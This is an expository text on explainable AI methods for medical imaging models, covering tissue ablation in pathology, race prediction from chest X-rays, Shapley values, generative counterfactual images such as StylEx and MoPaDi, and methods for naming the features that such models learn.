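Pathology models that average over patches accept any number of them, so researchers can delete tissue without replacing it and still test the original model. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in a method called HIPPO. Deleting a patch also changes the weights of the remaining patches, because the attention weights must still add up to 1. If three patches have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, deleting the first raises the others to 0.73 and 0.27. The prediction then changes partly because some evidence is gone and partly because the remaining evidence counts for more.

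The team first tested HIPPO on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, a task with a known answer. Pathologists had outlined the tumour on all 49 positive slides in a test set of 129. A model built on an encoder called UNI classified every slide correctly. After the team deleted all the tumour patches, the model still labelled 27% of the positive slides as cancer. When they also deleted the tissue within about a millimetre of the tumour, the figure fell to 12%. Much of the remaining signal therefore came from tissue around the tumour, which the usual accuracy figures did not show.

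The team found a different weakness when they inserted a small tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, into each of 80 healthy slides. The UNI model missed the patch in 33 slides. Three other models, including the one that was least accurate of the six on ordinary slides, found it every time. All 80 tests used the same patch, so the ranking might change with a different one.

Inserting a feature into other slides can also show whether it explains more than one error. One model missed the cancer on a slide where its attention was concentrated on fat. Deleting the fat corrected the error, but adding it to the other 48 positive slides made the model miss the cancer on only one more, so the fat was not a general cause of missed tumours.

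In another experiment, the team put a blue square on every healthy slide, to imitate a pathologist's marker pen, and trained a model on the result. The model was perfectly accurate, and its attention map highlighted the tumours. But deleting the tumours did not change its predictions, because it was using the blue square. Ablation therefore revealed an error that was not visible in the attention map. On a cancer slide, however, the cue was the absence of a square, which deletion cannot reveal. An automated search for influential patches found only small effects spread across the slide. The direct test would be to insert a square and see whether the prediction flips. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues call masking less appropriate for images that a model has classified as free of tumour.

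Researchers have also used HIPPO to examine models trained to predict survival. Patients whose tumours contain many lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, tend to have a better prognosis. The researchers added lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk slides to high-risk ones, and removed such patches from low-risk slides.

| Average risk score | Breast cancer | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk slides, before and after adding lymphocytes | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.25 |
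| Low-risk slides, before and after deleting lymphocytes | 0.002 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.126 |

Adding lymphocytes lowered the scores a great deal. Deleting them raised the breast cancer score by 179%, but the score was close to zero both before and after, so other tissue must be keeping these scores low. The melanoma result is good evidence about the model but poor evidence about patients, because the model's concordance index was only 0.557, where 0.5 is guessing. This index resembles the AUC but accounts for survival times.

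The survival models gave another reason to distrust attention. In 45% of the high-risk melanoma slides, the 1% of patches with the highest attention lowered the predicted risk. HIPPO's search found patches that raised the predicted risk on every such slide, but this is less impressive because the search selects patches by their effect on the score.

### When other parts hold the same information

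Ablation can also miss evidence that is present. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally cannot tell from an X-ray. On three large sets of chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of at least 0.98. Known differences between groups could not explain this, since body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave at most 0.65.

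The team then removed one kind of information after another. Networks trained on low-pass filtered images did well until the images were badly blurred, and those trained on high-pass filtered images did well even when the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. When the team limited the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was about 0.95, although some bone detail may have survived.

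The preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) gives AUCs for telling white patients from others when images are divided into a grid of nine equal cells. The team trained one set of networks on images with a single cell blacked out and another set on a single cell enlarged to full size.

| Row of the X-ray | One cell removed | Only one cell kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90–0.91 | 0.87–0.88 |
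| Middle | 0.91 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Bottom | 0.91 | 0.60–0.75 |

The other column shows that almost every part of the image carries a good deal of the signal, the top row most of all. The cells share so much of this information that removing any one of them barely worsens the prediction. The removal results alone could therefore give the false impression that no part of the image matters.

In some of the team's other tests, the networks had not been trained on the altered images. Blurring the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and covering the regions that attribution maps highlighted brought it as low as 0.67. Some of that drop probably occurred because the test images differed from the training images, rather than because information was missing, so these figures are not comparable with the grid results.

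After all this, Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the predictions. But ablation can sometimes point to an explanation. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate, did not carry over well to other hospitals and seemed to depend on known confounders.

Removing one part of an image at a time can miss signs that the prediction depends on. Suppose an image contains two signs, A and B, and the model's score is 0.8 when either or both are present and 0.2 when neither is. Removing only A or only B leaves the score unchanged, so both seem irrelevant, but removing both lowers it by 0.6.

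The Shapley value does register them, because it averages over both orders of adding the signs. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, and if it comes second, it adds nothing:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.8) = 0.3$$

By symmetry B also gets 0.3, and the two values add up to the full 0.6. But the Shapley value loses the fact that the signs are interchangeable. Three quite different models give the same 0.3:

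| How the signs combine | Both | Either alone | Neither | Effect of removing A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each adds its share | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both are needed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Reporting the scores for all the combinations is therefore better than reporting either summary alone. This is easy with two signs, but nine grid cells already have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 20 regions have more than a million. It takes less computation to remove each candidate individually, keep each candidate on its own, and then remove the likely substitutes together. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more of the input and looking for a sudden drop, which can mark when the last of a set of redundant features disappears.

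### Stating the hypothesis before the test

An ablation result supports a hypothesis about a place or a scale, such as "the networks need fine detail near the optic disc". To make that testable, researchers should fix the region, the fill, the control and the smallest effect that counts before they see the result. For the anaemia networks, a suitable statement might be:

> Covering a circle 1.5 disc diameters wide, centred on the optic disc, lowers the AUC for anaemia by at least 0.03 more than covering a circle of the same size on the opposite side of the macula. The AUCs are measured on photographs not used so far and averaged over ten networks trained for each mask.

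If the difference is smaller than 0.03, the hypothesis fails. Because this version retrains the networks, success would mean that the area around the disc holds information that the rest of the photograph lacks. To test a claim about one existing network, the team would make the same comparison without retraining. In either case the team needs new photographs, because the hypothesis came from the earlier masks.

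A hypothesis can easily omit the minimum effect that would count as support. In *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* (2026), Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues trained models to predict a genetic score for the risk of relapse from pathology slides. Because the genes in the score reflect the tumour itself, they hypothesised that tumour tissue would be both necessary and sufficient for a high predicted score. Deleting the tumour significantly lowered the high scores in every model, but the fall ranged from 0.12 standard deviations in one model to 1.77 in another. With a minimum of, say, half a standard deviation, the hypothesis would have held for some models and failed for others, which is more informative than a significant result for all of them.

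Even a well-planned deletion does not show which property of the tissue matters, because it only compares having a patch with not having it. *SCALE* (2026) notes that methods that add or remove patches cannot synthesise the change in the tissue that would alter the prediction.

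## Generating images that show what would change the prediction

A counterfactual image changes the model's prediction by altering properties such as bone density or the width of the gap in a knee joint, while leaving the joint in place. A specialist can compare it with the original to see what changed.

### The objective

Let $x$ be the original image, $S$ the model's score and $t$ the score the researchers want. They look for the image

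$$x^* = \underset{x' \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \Big[ d(x, x') + \lambda\,\big(S(x') - t\big)^2 \Big],$$

where $d$ measures how much two images differ, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of images that a generator can produce, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reaching the target relative to staying close to the original. The target can be any score. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes a method that moves the predicted probability to any chosen value between 0 and 1, so researchers can make a series of images that runs from low to high risk. They can morph an ECG in the same way.

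The search needs a generator because, if it can change any pixel, it usually finds faint noise that flips the prediction without visibly changing the image. This noise reveals a weakness of neural networks, but a specialist can't learn anything about the body from it. A generator trained to produce realistic images mostly rules out such noise, so the search has to change something else, such as the width of a vessel.

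The closest image often combines several changes. Many models first compute an unbounded score $s$, called the logit, and convert it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a generator describes each retina by two numbers, vessel width $z_1$ and paleness $z_2$, and the logit is $2z_1 + z_2 - 6$. A retina with $z = (1, 2)$ has a logit of −2, or a probability of 12%, and the target is a logit of 2, or 88%. The smallest change that reaches the target widens the vessels by 1.6 units and increases paleness by 0.8, a distance of 1.79. Changing only vessel width would require a distance of 2. The search therefore returns a retina that has changed in two ways, and a viewer can't tell how much each change contributed.

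### How generators produce realistic images

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. Researchers can alter the image by changing the numbers before decoding them, although simple autoencoders tend to blur fine detail.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces sharper images. It trains two networks against each other. The generator learns to make images that are hard to distinguish from real ones, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart.

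A diffusion model learns to remove noise that researchers have added to images in small steps. To edit a real image, researchers can add some noise and let the model remove it under new conditions. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in brain scans, adding too little noise leaves part of the disease in the image, while adding too much erases the person's own anatomy.

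Early medical work translated whole images from one class into another. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did this for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals Using Image Translation* (2020). According to Lang and colleagues, image translation cannot separate the attributes that differ between classes, and the most striking or familiar change can hide the rest.

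Even so, whole-image counterfactuals can convey more than attribution maps. In *GANterfactual* (2022), Mertes, Huber and colleagues asked people without medical training to guess how a pneumonia model would label 12 X-rays. Those who had studied counterfactual images guessed significantly better than those who had studied either of two kinds of attribution map. The model's decisions depended heavily on how cloudy certain areas of the lung looked. The maps mostly marked those areas whether they were cloudy or clear, while the counterfactual images made them cloudier or clearer.

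### StylEx, step by step

To separate the attributes, Lang and colleagues used StylEx, a method built on the GAN StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 generates each image from several thousand style coordinates, numbers that each control some aspect of the image. The team started with the trained model $C$ that they wanted to explain and kept it fixed throughout. They then trained an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator together.

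Part of the training objective is a reconstruction loss, which penalises differences between an image $X$ and the copy that the generator makes of it:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = |X - G(E(X))| + \text{LPIPS}\big(X, G(E(X))\big)$$

The first term compares the pixels of the two images. The second, LPIPS, compares how another neural network responds to them, which matches human judgements of similarity more closely.

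A copy can look right but lack the detail that the model relies on, so StylEx adds a classifier loss:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \text{KL}\big(C(X),\, C(G(E(X)))\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the model assigns a retinal image a probability of 0.8, but the generator's copy omits a few tiny haemorrhages, which lowers the probability to 0.5. The reconstruction loss hardly changes, but the classifier loss rises from 0 to 0.19, so training leads the generator to include the haemorrhages. The full objective adds both losses, each with a weight of 0.1, to the usual adversarial loss between generator and discriminator.

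StylEx also gives the generator the model's prediction, $C(X)$, directly. It joins the prediction to the encoder's list of numbers and computes the style coordinates from the combined list. This makes it easier for some coordinates to represent what the model responds to, but it may also let a coordinate represent anything that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not the model uses it.

To search for attributes, the team starts with the 5,952 style coordinates in this StyleGAN2 and discards the first 2,048, which tend to make coarse and unrealistic changes. It then takes 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and moves each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations. The model scores every altered image, and a coordinate counts as affecting an image if the predicted probability changes by more than 0.15.

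A coordinate passes if it affects more than about 10% of the images in each class, or more than about 20% in one of them. The team adjusted the 10% threshold by hand for each model to leave roughly ten attributes, so the number of attributes is not evidence of how many signals a model uses.

A last filter removes coordinates that make the same class more likely whether they are raised or lowered. The two changes should favor opposite classes, and when they don't, the altered images have probably left the range in which the model's predictions are meaningful. The filter would also remove a real sign that raises risk at both extremes, such as a vessel that is dangerous when very narrow or very wide.

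The size of the shift is a weakness. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, only about one image in 30,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the average. So a coordinate can pass because of how it affects images far more extreme than those of nearly all real patients. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large shifts can produce unrealistic images.

### What the eight models responded to

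The team applied StylEx to eight models and showed the results to its expert panel.

| Image and prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed the filters | Attributes the panel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye: cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye: low haemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Outer eye: high HbA1c | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Retina: sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina: high systolic pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
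| Retina: smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray: abnormal | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray: Black race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

Four of the models fell short of the AUC threshold of about 0.8 that Lang and colleagues had set. Two came close, but the models for HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) and smoking reached only 0.70 and 0.71.

The panel had time for 15 of the 42 attributes that passed. One expert in each field chose them because they were clear, realistic and different from one another. This is sensible when time is short, but it favours signs that specialists can already recognise.

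Some attributes were known signs. Raising the predicted chance of cataract made white spokes grow from the edge of the lens towards its centre. Raising the predicted chance that an X-ray was abnormal made the heart's left ventricle larger. In retinal photographs, the veins widened as the predicted chance of smoking rose, and the arteries narrowed as the predicted chance of high blood pressure rose. These changes are more specific than the attribution maps of Poplin and colleagues, which highlighted the vessels for both predictions.

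These rediscoveries are positive controls because they show that the method can find well-established signs. They don't measure how many signs it misses, since the team did not start from a list of known signs and count how many StylEx recovered.

Other attributes were probably confounders. For example, thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. The same model had also learned to predict sex, so the team could test whether sex explained the link. They found that more eyeliner made the model more likely to predict that the patient was female.

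For chest X-rays, image exposure affected the prediction of abnormality, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The abstract and discussion link abnormality to underexposure, whereas the results and supplement describe darker, overexposed images. The panel suggested that the model was detecting portable machines, which hospitals use at the bedside of sicker patients and which more often overexpose the image. That explanation and the panel's own description of the altered X-rays, recorded in the supplement, both fit overexposure, so the abstract is probably wrong.

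The models that predicted race are harder to explain. Gichoya and colleagues had removed one kind of information after another without isolating a feature that accounted for the predictions. When researchers applied StylEx to a similar model, they found that more conspicuous bones, lower collarbones and smaller upper lungs all raised the predicted chance that a patient was Black. The panel considered the last two likely confounders, although the direction of the collarbone effect surprised them. More conspicuous bones cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier networks still predicted race well without most of the information about bone density.

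A few attributes might be discoveries. The choroid, a layer of vessels behind the retina, changed with predicted sex. In photographs of the outer eye, a paler eyelid margin raised the predicted chance of high HbA1c. The panel proposed that the paleness reflects disease of the meibomian glands, which produce oil at the edge of the eyelid. This disease is more common in people with diabetes.

The eyelid finding deserves caution, partly because it comes from the weakest of the eight models. Everyone in the dataset already had diabetes, so the model separated people with poorly controlled diabetes from others with diabetes. A difference between diabetic and healthy people therefore supports the explanation only indirectly. The panel also listed other possible causes, including medications, irritants and makeup. To test the finding, researchers could measure eyelid paleness in new patients and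 compare people of the same age and sex.

The experts could see some other attributes changing but could not describe or explain them. In these cases, StylEx had isolated something that changed the prediction, but nobody could turn it into a hypothesis.

### Diffusion models in pathology

GANs often have trouble reproducing images with rich textures, such as tissue slides, according to *DiffExplainer*, a paper that proposes a diffusion-based alternative. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, apply diffusion to slides with a method called MoPaDi. It combines a diffusion model with an encoder that summarises each patch of tissue in 512 numbers, $z$. The method first finds the noise $x_T$ that the diffusion model $D$ would turn back into the original patch, and keeps that noise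 fixed to preserve detail. It then changes the summary and generates a new patch $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{z} = z + 512\,\alpha\, d, \qquad \hat{x} = D(x_T, \hat{z})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $d$ its direction. For models that make one prediction from many patches, $d$ is the gradient of the logit for the target class, the direction in which a small change raises the logit fastest. In the two-number retina example above, that direction is (2, 1), so vessel width and paleness change together. MoPaDi's images therefore show a combined change, whereas StylEx is designed to change one attribute at a time.

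The main test was predicting microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer. This instability is a sign of faulty DNA repair, and laboratories detect it from the tumour's genes. The model reached an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection, so Žigutytė and colleagues treated it mainly as a case study in auditing. On each slide, they altered the five patches that contributed most to the prediction. As the predicted instability rose, solid sheets of tumour replaced glands and the amount of mucus increased. Cell-counting software also detected more immune cells. These changes all match what pathologists already know about such tumours.

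On other tasks, nearly all of the altered patches switched class, including 98.8% in a test on two kinds of lung cancer. High rates were expected, because the team had chosen the sizes of the changes by increasing $\alpha$ until most predictions flipped. A better check used three other models, each with a different encoder, that had played no part in the editing. Their predictions on the colorectal patches also moved in the intended direction. This makes an artefact of one network less likely, but all three models had learned from the same patches and could share a confounder.

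The check also matters because MoPaDi steers a model that works from MoPaDi's own 512-number summaries. If a hospital already has an outcome-trained model with a different encoder, the altered patches may not show what that model uses. The hospital would have to run its own model on them to find out.

Editing a few patches may also be too little to change the prediction when the evidence is spread over a slide. *SCALE* (2026) edits a growing share of the tissue and measures the prediction after each step. In slides of normal colon, editing about 6% of the patches raised the predicted probability of tumour to nearly 1. In head and neck cancer, the prediction changed from negative to positive for human papillomavirus only after half of the tissue was edited, and editing the whole slide raised the probability to only about 0.7. The amount of tissue that has to change suggests whether pathologists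 should look for a small focus or a widespread pattern.

Six pathologists also compared 30 edited images with their originals without knowing which was which. Two pathologists judged each pair, and in 58 of the 60 judgements they picked the edited image as closer to the target class. This is good evidence that the method can make tissue look more like the target class. But it does so by steering tissue towards patterns already associated with that class, which pathologists would probably recognise. The test therefore does not show whether the method can reveal an unfamiliar sign.

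### Why a counterfactual image does not show a different disease course

So far, "counterfactual" has referred to an image that shows what would change a model's prediction. In the theory of causation, however, a counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same patient if some fact had been different.

Adding eyeliner to an image of a woman produces a valid counterfactual for the model, because it raises the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. But developing anaemia would not have caused her to wear more eyeliner. A causal counterfactual, which shows how she would look with anaemia, would leave the makeup unchanged and probably make the lining of her eyelids paler, even if the model ignored that lining.

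Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, aim to generate causal counterfactuals. They treat an X-ray as the result of a mechanism, $x = f(pa, u)$. Here $pa$ stands for recorded causes, such as the patient's age, sex, fluid around the lungs and the direction of the beam, and $u$ covers everything else about that patient and scan. Generating a causal counterfactual involves inferring $u$ from the real image, changing one recorded cause, and running the mechanism again with the same $u$.

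The width of the heart's shadow makes a simple example. In a bedside X-ray, the beam enters from the front and enlarges the shadow. Suppose the mechanism is

$$\text{width} = 12 + 1.5v + u$$

in centimetres, where $v$ is 1 for a bedside X-ray and 0 for a standard one. If a patient's bedside X-ray shows a width of 15, then $u$ is 1.5. Setting $v$ to 0 and keeping $u$ gives a width of 13.5 for the standard X-ray that the patient never had.

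That answer depends on the mechanism being right. The beam might add only 1 centimetre, and the other 0.5 might appear because patients too ill to stand tend to have larger hearts. The correct answer would then be 14. Xing and colleagues have to assume that there is no unrecorded factor like this. They acknowledge that real data probably violate the assumption and that it cannot be tested directly with observational data.

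The causes can also affect one another. More fluid around the lungs makes patients less mobile, so they are more likely to have a bedside X-ray. A causal counterfactual with more fluid may therefore also need a different X-ray view. A search for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction does not require that change of view.

Disease can also have indirect effects, such as the brain shrinkage that can follow a stroke. Ben Alaya, Lang and colleagues (2024), who developed a brain scan editing method called MedEdit, note that existing methods often add a stroke without this shrinkage, while others change so much of the scan that it no longer corresponds to the original patient. An edited scan may therefore change a stroke model's prediction but poorly show how that patient's brain would look after a stroke.

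Images that change a known cause can still be useful for studying a model. Xing and colleagues trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the view and the fluid were correlated to different degrees. They switched the view in each test image and recorded how often the prediction changed. It changed in 11% of images when the training data had no artificial link between view and fluid, and in 47% when the link was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models, so it did not reveal the growing reliance on the view. Switching the view gives direct evidence about the models, and it requires only that the edit changes the view without changing the fluid.

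### Edits that change too much

Changing a single coordinate can alter several properties of an image at once. A generator may widen a vessel and darken it in the same step, because the two often occur together in its training images. Someone may then attribute a change in the prediction to the width when the colour caused it. Researchers can detect this by measuring several properties before and after the edit, then changing each one separately to see which affects the prediction.

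*SCALE* shows how difficult the separation is. Steering one learned feature at a time often caused unintended changes or visible artefacts. Steering towards a whole pattern of features typical of the target produced more coherent images, but a pattern can combine several properties, so these images may be worse at isolating a single property.

In MoPaDi's colorectal images, the edits changed both the tissue and the colour of the stain, which often differs between hospitals. To separate the two, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids from each original image and its edited version, one with the original tissue and the new stain, and the other with the new tissue and the original stain. They then used Shapley values to divide the change in the logit between stain and tissue.

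Suppose the original image has a logit of −4, the new stain alone gives −3, the new tissue alone gives 2, and both together give 4. The new stain then adds 1 on the original tissue and 2 on the new tissue. The average of these, 1.5, is the stain's share of the total change of 8, and the tissue accounts for the other 6.5.

In the real data, edits towards high instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Changes to tissue contributed a median of 7.4, and changes to stain contributed a median of 1.1. The signal is therefore unlikely to be purely a stain artefact, although software cannot separate stain from tissue perfectly.

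*CPathOGen* (Rai, 2026) uses a generator with separate controls for the arrangement of cells, the shape of their nuclei and the stain. A researcher can change one property and measure how the prediction changes. This suits testing an existing hypothesis, whereas StylEx and MoPaDi are better suited to suggesting one.

### Changes the generator invents

Generators fill in whatever makes a picture plausible, including details that have no effect on the prediction. A blinded test of realism cannot rule out such details, because they can look real too. Four raters took MoPaDi's synthetic patches for real ones in 41.7% of cases, which shows that the images are often convincing, but not that every detail in them affects the prediction.

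Comparing generated images with real images of the target class can reveal some of the generator's errors. When MoPaDi altered image patches of lobular breast cancer to look like ductal cancer, the results still had more connective tissue and fewer epithelial cells than real ductal cancers, so a pathologist who relied on them would misjudge those proportions.

A stricter test uses cases with a known answer. Lawry Aguila and colleagues added artificial lesions to healthy brain scans, used several methods to remove them, and compared the results with the original scans. In one dataset, their own method produced images in which the outline of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, overlapped with the original by 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.77 for an older diffusion method, so that method had changed anatomy it should have left alone.

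When no original exists, researchers can check for consistency. An edit that asks for no change should return the same image, and an edit followed by its reverse should do so too. They can also use separate classifiers to check that the intended property has changed and the others have not. Xing and colleagues ran such tests on four generators, and the results for adding or removing fluid around the lungs show how the goals conflict:

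| Generator | Edits a separate classifier confirmed | Difference after undoing the edit (lower is better) | Distance from real images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered autoencoder | 99% | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion model | 34% | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Flow model working on pixels | 50% | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| The team's flow model | 66% | 0.039 | 0.83 |

(Flow models are closely related to diffusion models.) The autoencoder changed the classifier's prediction as intended almost every time, clearly more often than the other methods, but its images were the least realistic and changed the most after a round trip. Some of its success may come from changes that affect the classifier but don't look like fluid.

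### Signals the generator cannot draw

If a generator cannot reproduce a signal, no search through its coordinates will find it. In StylEx's retinal tasks, the models learned from images 587 pixels wide, but the generator produced images only 512 pixels wide, so it may have lost some of the finest detail. The 2,048 discarded coordinates could also have held a real signal, especially one that affects the overall shape of the image.

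The simplest check is to have the generator copy every test image without altering it, then run the original model on the copies. If the AUC falls, say from 0.85 to 0.75, the copies lack something the model uses, and any list of attributes from that generator will be incomplete. StylEx's classifier loss is meant to prevent this, but a team should still report the AUC on copies of images that the generator did not train on. General measures of image similarity can't replace this check, because a faint sign may occupy very few pixels.

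Researchers can also test a method on images with a planted signal. *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* tests its method on simulated brain scans with known disease features, as well as on real scans of people with Parkinson's disease. It averages the changes over all the scans in a standard brain space, so nobody has to pick examples by hand. A planted signal should resemble the one the team hopes to find, because a method that recovers a shrunken brain region could still miss a change in texture a few pixels wide.

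## Naming the feature and defining how to measure it

Once researchers have a set of altered images, someone has to describe what changed. This description is a hypothesis about what the images have in common, and it can be wrong even when the images are good. A viewer may name the most striking or familiar change and miss the one that affected the model's prediction. The name may also be too broad, such as "abnormal vessels", or fit only the few images the viewer studied.

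A loose name loses part of the signal, and Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, proved a limit on how much. Let $Z$ be 1 in cases that have the model's signal and 0 in the others, let $N$ do the same for the named feature, and let $Y$ be the outcome. The measure of how well a feature predicts is the gap in outcome rates between cases with and without it:

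$$D(Z) = \big|E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\big|$$

Precision is the share of cases with the named feature that also have the signal, and recall is the share of cases with the signal that also have the named feature. The theorem is

$$|D(N) - D(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min\big(P(N=0),\, P(Z=0)\big)}.$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the signal and half of them relapse, compared with 10% of the other 800. The gap is 40 points. If 200 patients also fit the name, and 160 of them have the signal, precision and recall are both 0.8. The theorem then limits the drop in the gap to 0.2/0.8, or 25 points, so the named feature must give a gap of at least 15 points. If relapse depends only on the signal, the gap is 30 points, because 42% of patients with the named feature relapse and 12% of the others do. If the name is worse, and only 100 of the 200 patients who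 fit it have the signal, the gap falls to 15 points and the theorem no longer guarantees any gap. A named feature can therefore give a disappointing result because the name is poor, even though the signal is real.

### Naming what changes in pairs of faces

The most careful measurement of this step comes from an economics paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan's *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They studied judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, rather than a medical outcome. They trained a neural network on 22,696 cases to predict the decision from the mug shot alone. Its AUC was 0.625 on 9,604 other cases, compared with 0.78 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender. Known features, including race, skin tone and how trustworthy a face looks, explained only 22% of the variation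 in the network's predictions.

To show what else the network had learned, they trained a GAN on the mug shots and used it to make pairs of synthetic faces. They used synthetic faces because two real faces differ in so many irrelevant ways that comparing them suggests many false leads. For each pair, they started from a random synthetic face and changed it in small steps that moved the predicted chance of detention, while staying within the range of faces the GAN could produce. In one pair, the predicted chance was 41% for one face and 13% for the other.

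The researchers recruited paid online participants to name the differences, because they feared that a researcher might read their own ideas into the images, as people do with ink blots. They call this the Rorschach test problem. They first tried the procedure on age, a feature with a known answer. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

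Fifty-four participants each saw 50 pairs of morphed faces and guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk of detention. They learned the right answer after each pair and earned money for correct guesses. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Participants who judged pairs of real mug shots, also with feedback, were right only 51.4% of the time over their last 40 pairs.

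These two figures are not directly comparable because the right answer for the morphed pairs was the network's prediction, while for the real pairs it was the judge's decision, which is much harder to predict. The network would rank only 62.5% of random real pairs correctly, and the real pairs people saw were harder because the researchers had matched them on gender, race and age. The improvement during the morphed task is better evidence that people learned something from the images.

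Participants then described the differences they had seen. Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the comments into categories. A comment counted towards a category if at least two of them put it there. Nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the person looked. That is a lot of agreement for an open question, although most participants named something else.

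To check the name, 343 other people rated more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. A rise of one standard deviation in grooming went with a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the network's predicted chance of detention. If the first group had misread the morphed faces, the ratings should have had no relation to the network's predictions.

### A second feature, and how much the names explain

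Grooming accounted for only a small part of the predictions, so Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with grooming held constant. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and skin tone, and trained a new network on the matched cases. They did this rather than keep a predicted grooming score fixed while morphing, because errors in that score would build up over hundreds of steps. When 52 participants saw pairs of faces morphed with the new network, about 22% of their comments referred to a heavy or full face. Separate raters again scored real photographs for the new feature.

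| Ratings of real photographs | Variation explained in the network's predictions | Variation explained in judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Both, plus known features | 27% | 2.2% |

Named features still don't account for almost three quarters of the variation in the predictions. Some of that variation may be network error unrelated to what judges do, so the share left to discover may be smaller.

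The evidence is stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. The association between heavy-facedness and judges' decisions hardly changed after the researchers controlled for grooming and the known features. The association for grooming roughly halved with similar controls and was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers had also held out 19,009 cases until the journal accepted the paper, and the main results were similar in those cases.

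Neither feature seems to have been common knowledge. When fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained how judges decide, the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

Naming may be harder in medicine. Judges see faces much as the participants do, so whatever sways a judge is probably something other people can notice and describe. But whether a tumour relapses may depend on features that have no name. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a concept that people do not yet understand.

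### How experts name features

Online volunteers cannot describe a retina in clinical terms, so medical studies ask specialists. An interdisciplinary panel like the one Lang and colleagues used is good at suggesting causes because its members have different expertise. A social scientist may think of makeup, for example, while an eye doctor thinks of glands. But the panel gives one joint description of each image, so we can't tell whether a second panel would describe it the same way.

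Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) used two independent teams in *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*. The study examined age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Its network was self-supervised, not outcome-trained. It learned from 46,496 unlabeled scans by giving similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same scan. Software then sorted scans with similar descriptions into 30 clusters.

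Each team consisted of a senior and a junior ophthalmologist. For each cluster, they looked at ten random scans from different patients, with attribution maps, and proposed up to three common features in clinical language. They then looked at ten more scans from the cluster and kept a feature only if it also described most of them. Each team did this in a 90-minute interview.

The teams gave the same description for 27 of the 30 clusters. Of these, 23 related to the disease and four to scan quality or position. Seven of the 23 matched signs in existing grading systems, while the other 16 were subtypes or combinations that those systems do not use. Both teams were most interested in a cluster that combined severe atrophy with a thick choroid, because atrophy usually occurs with a thin choroid.

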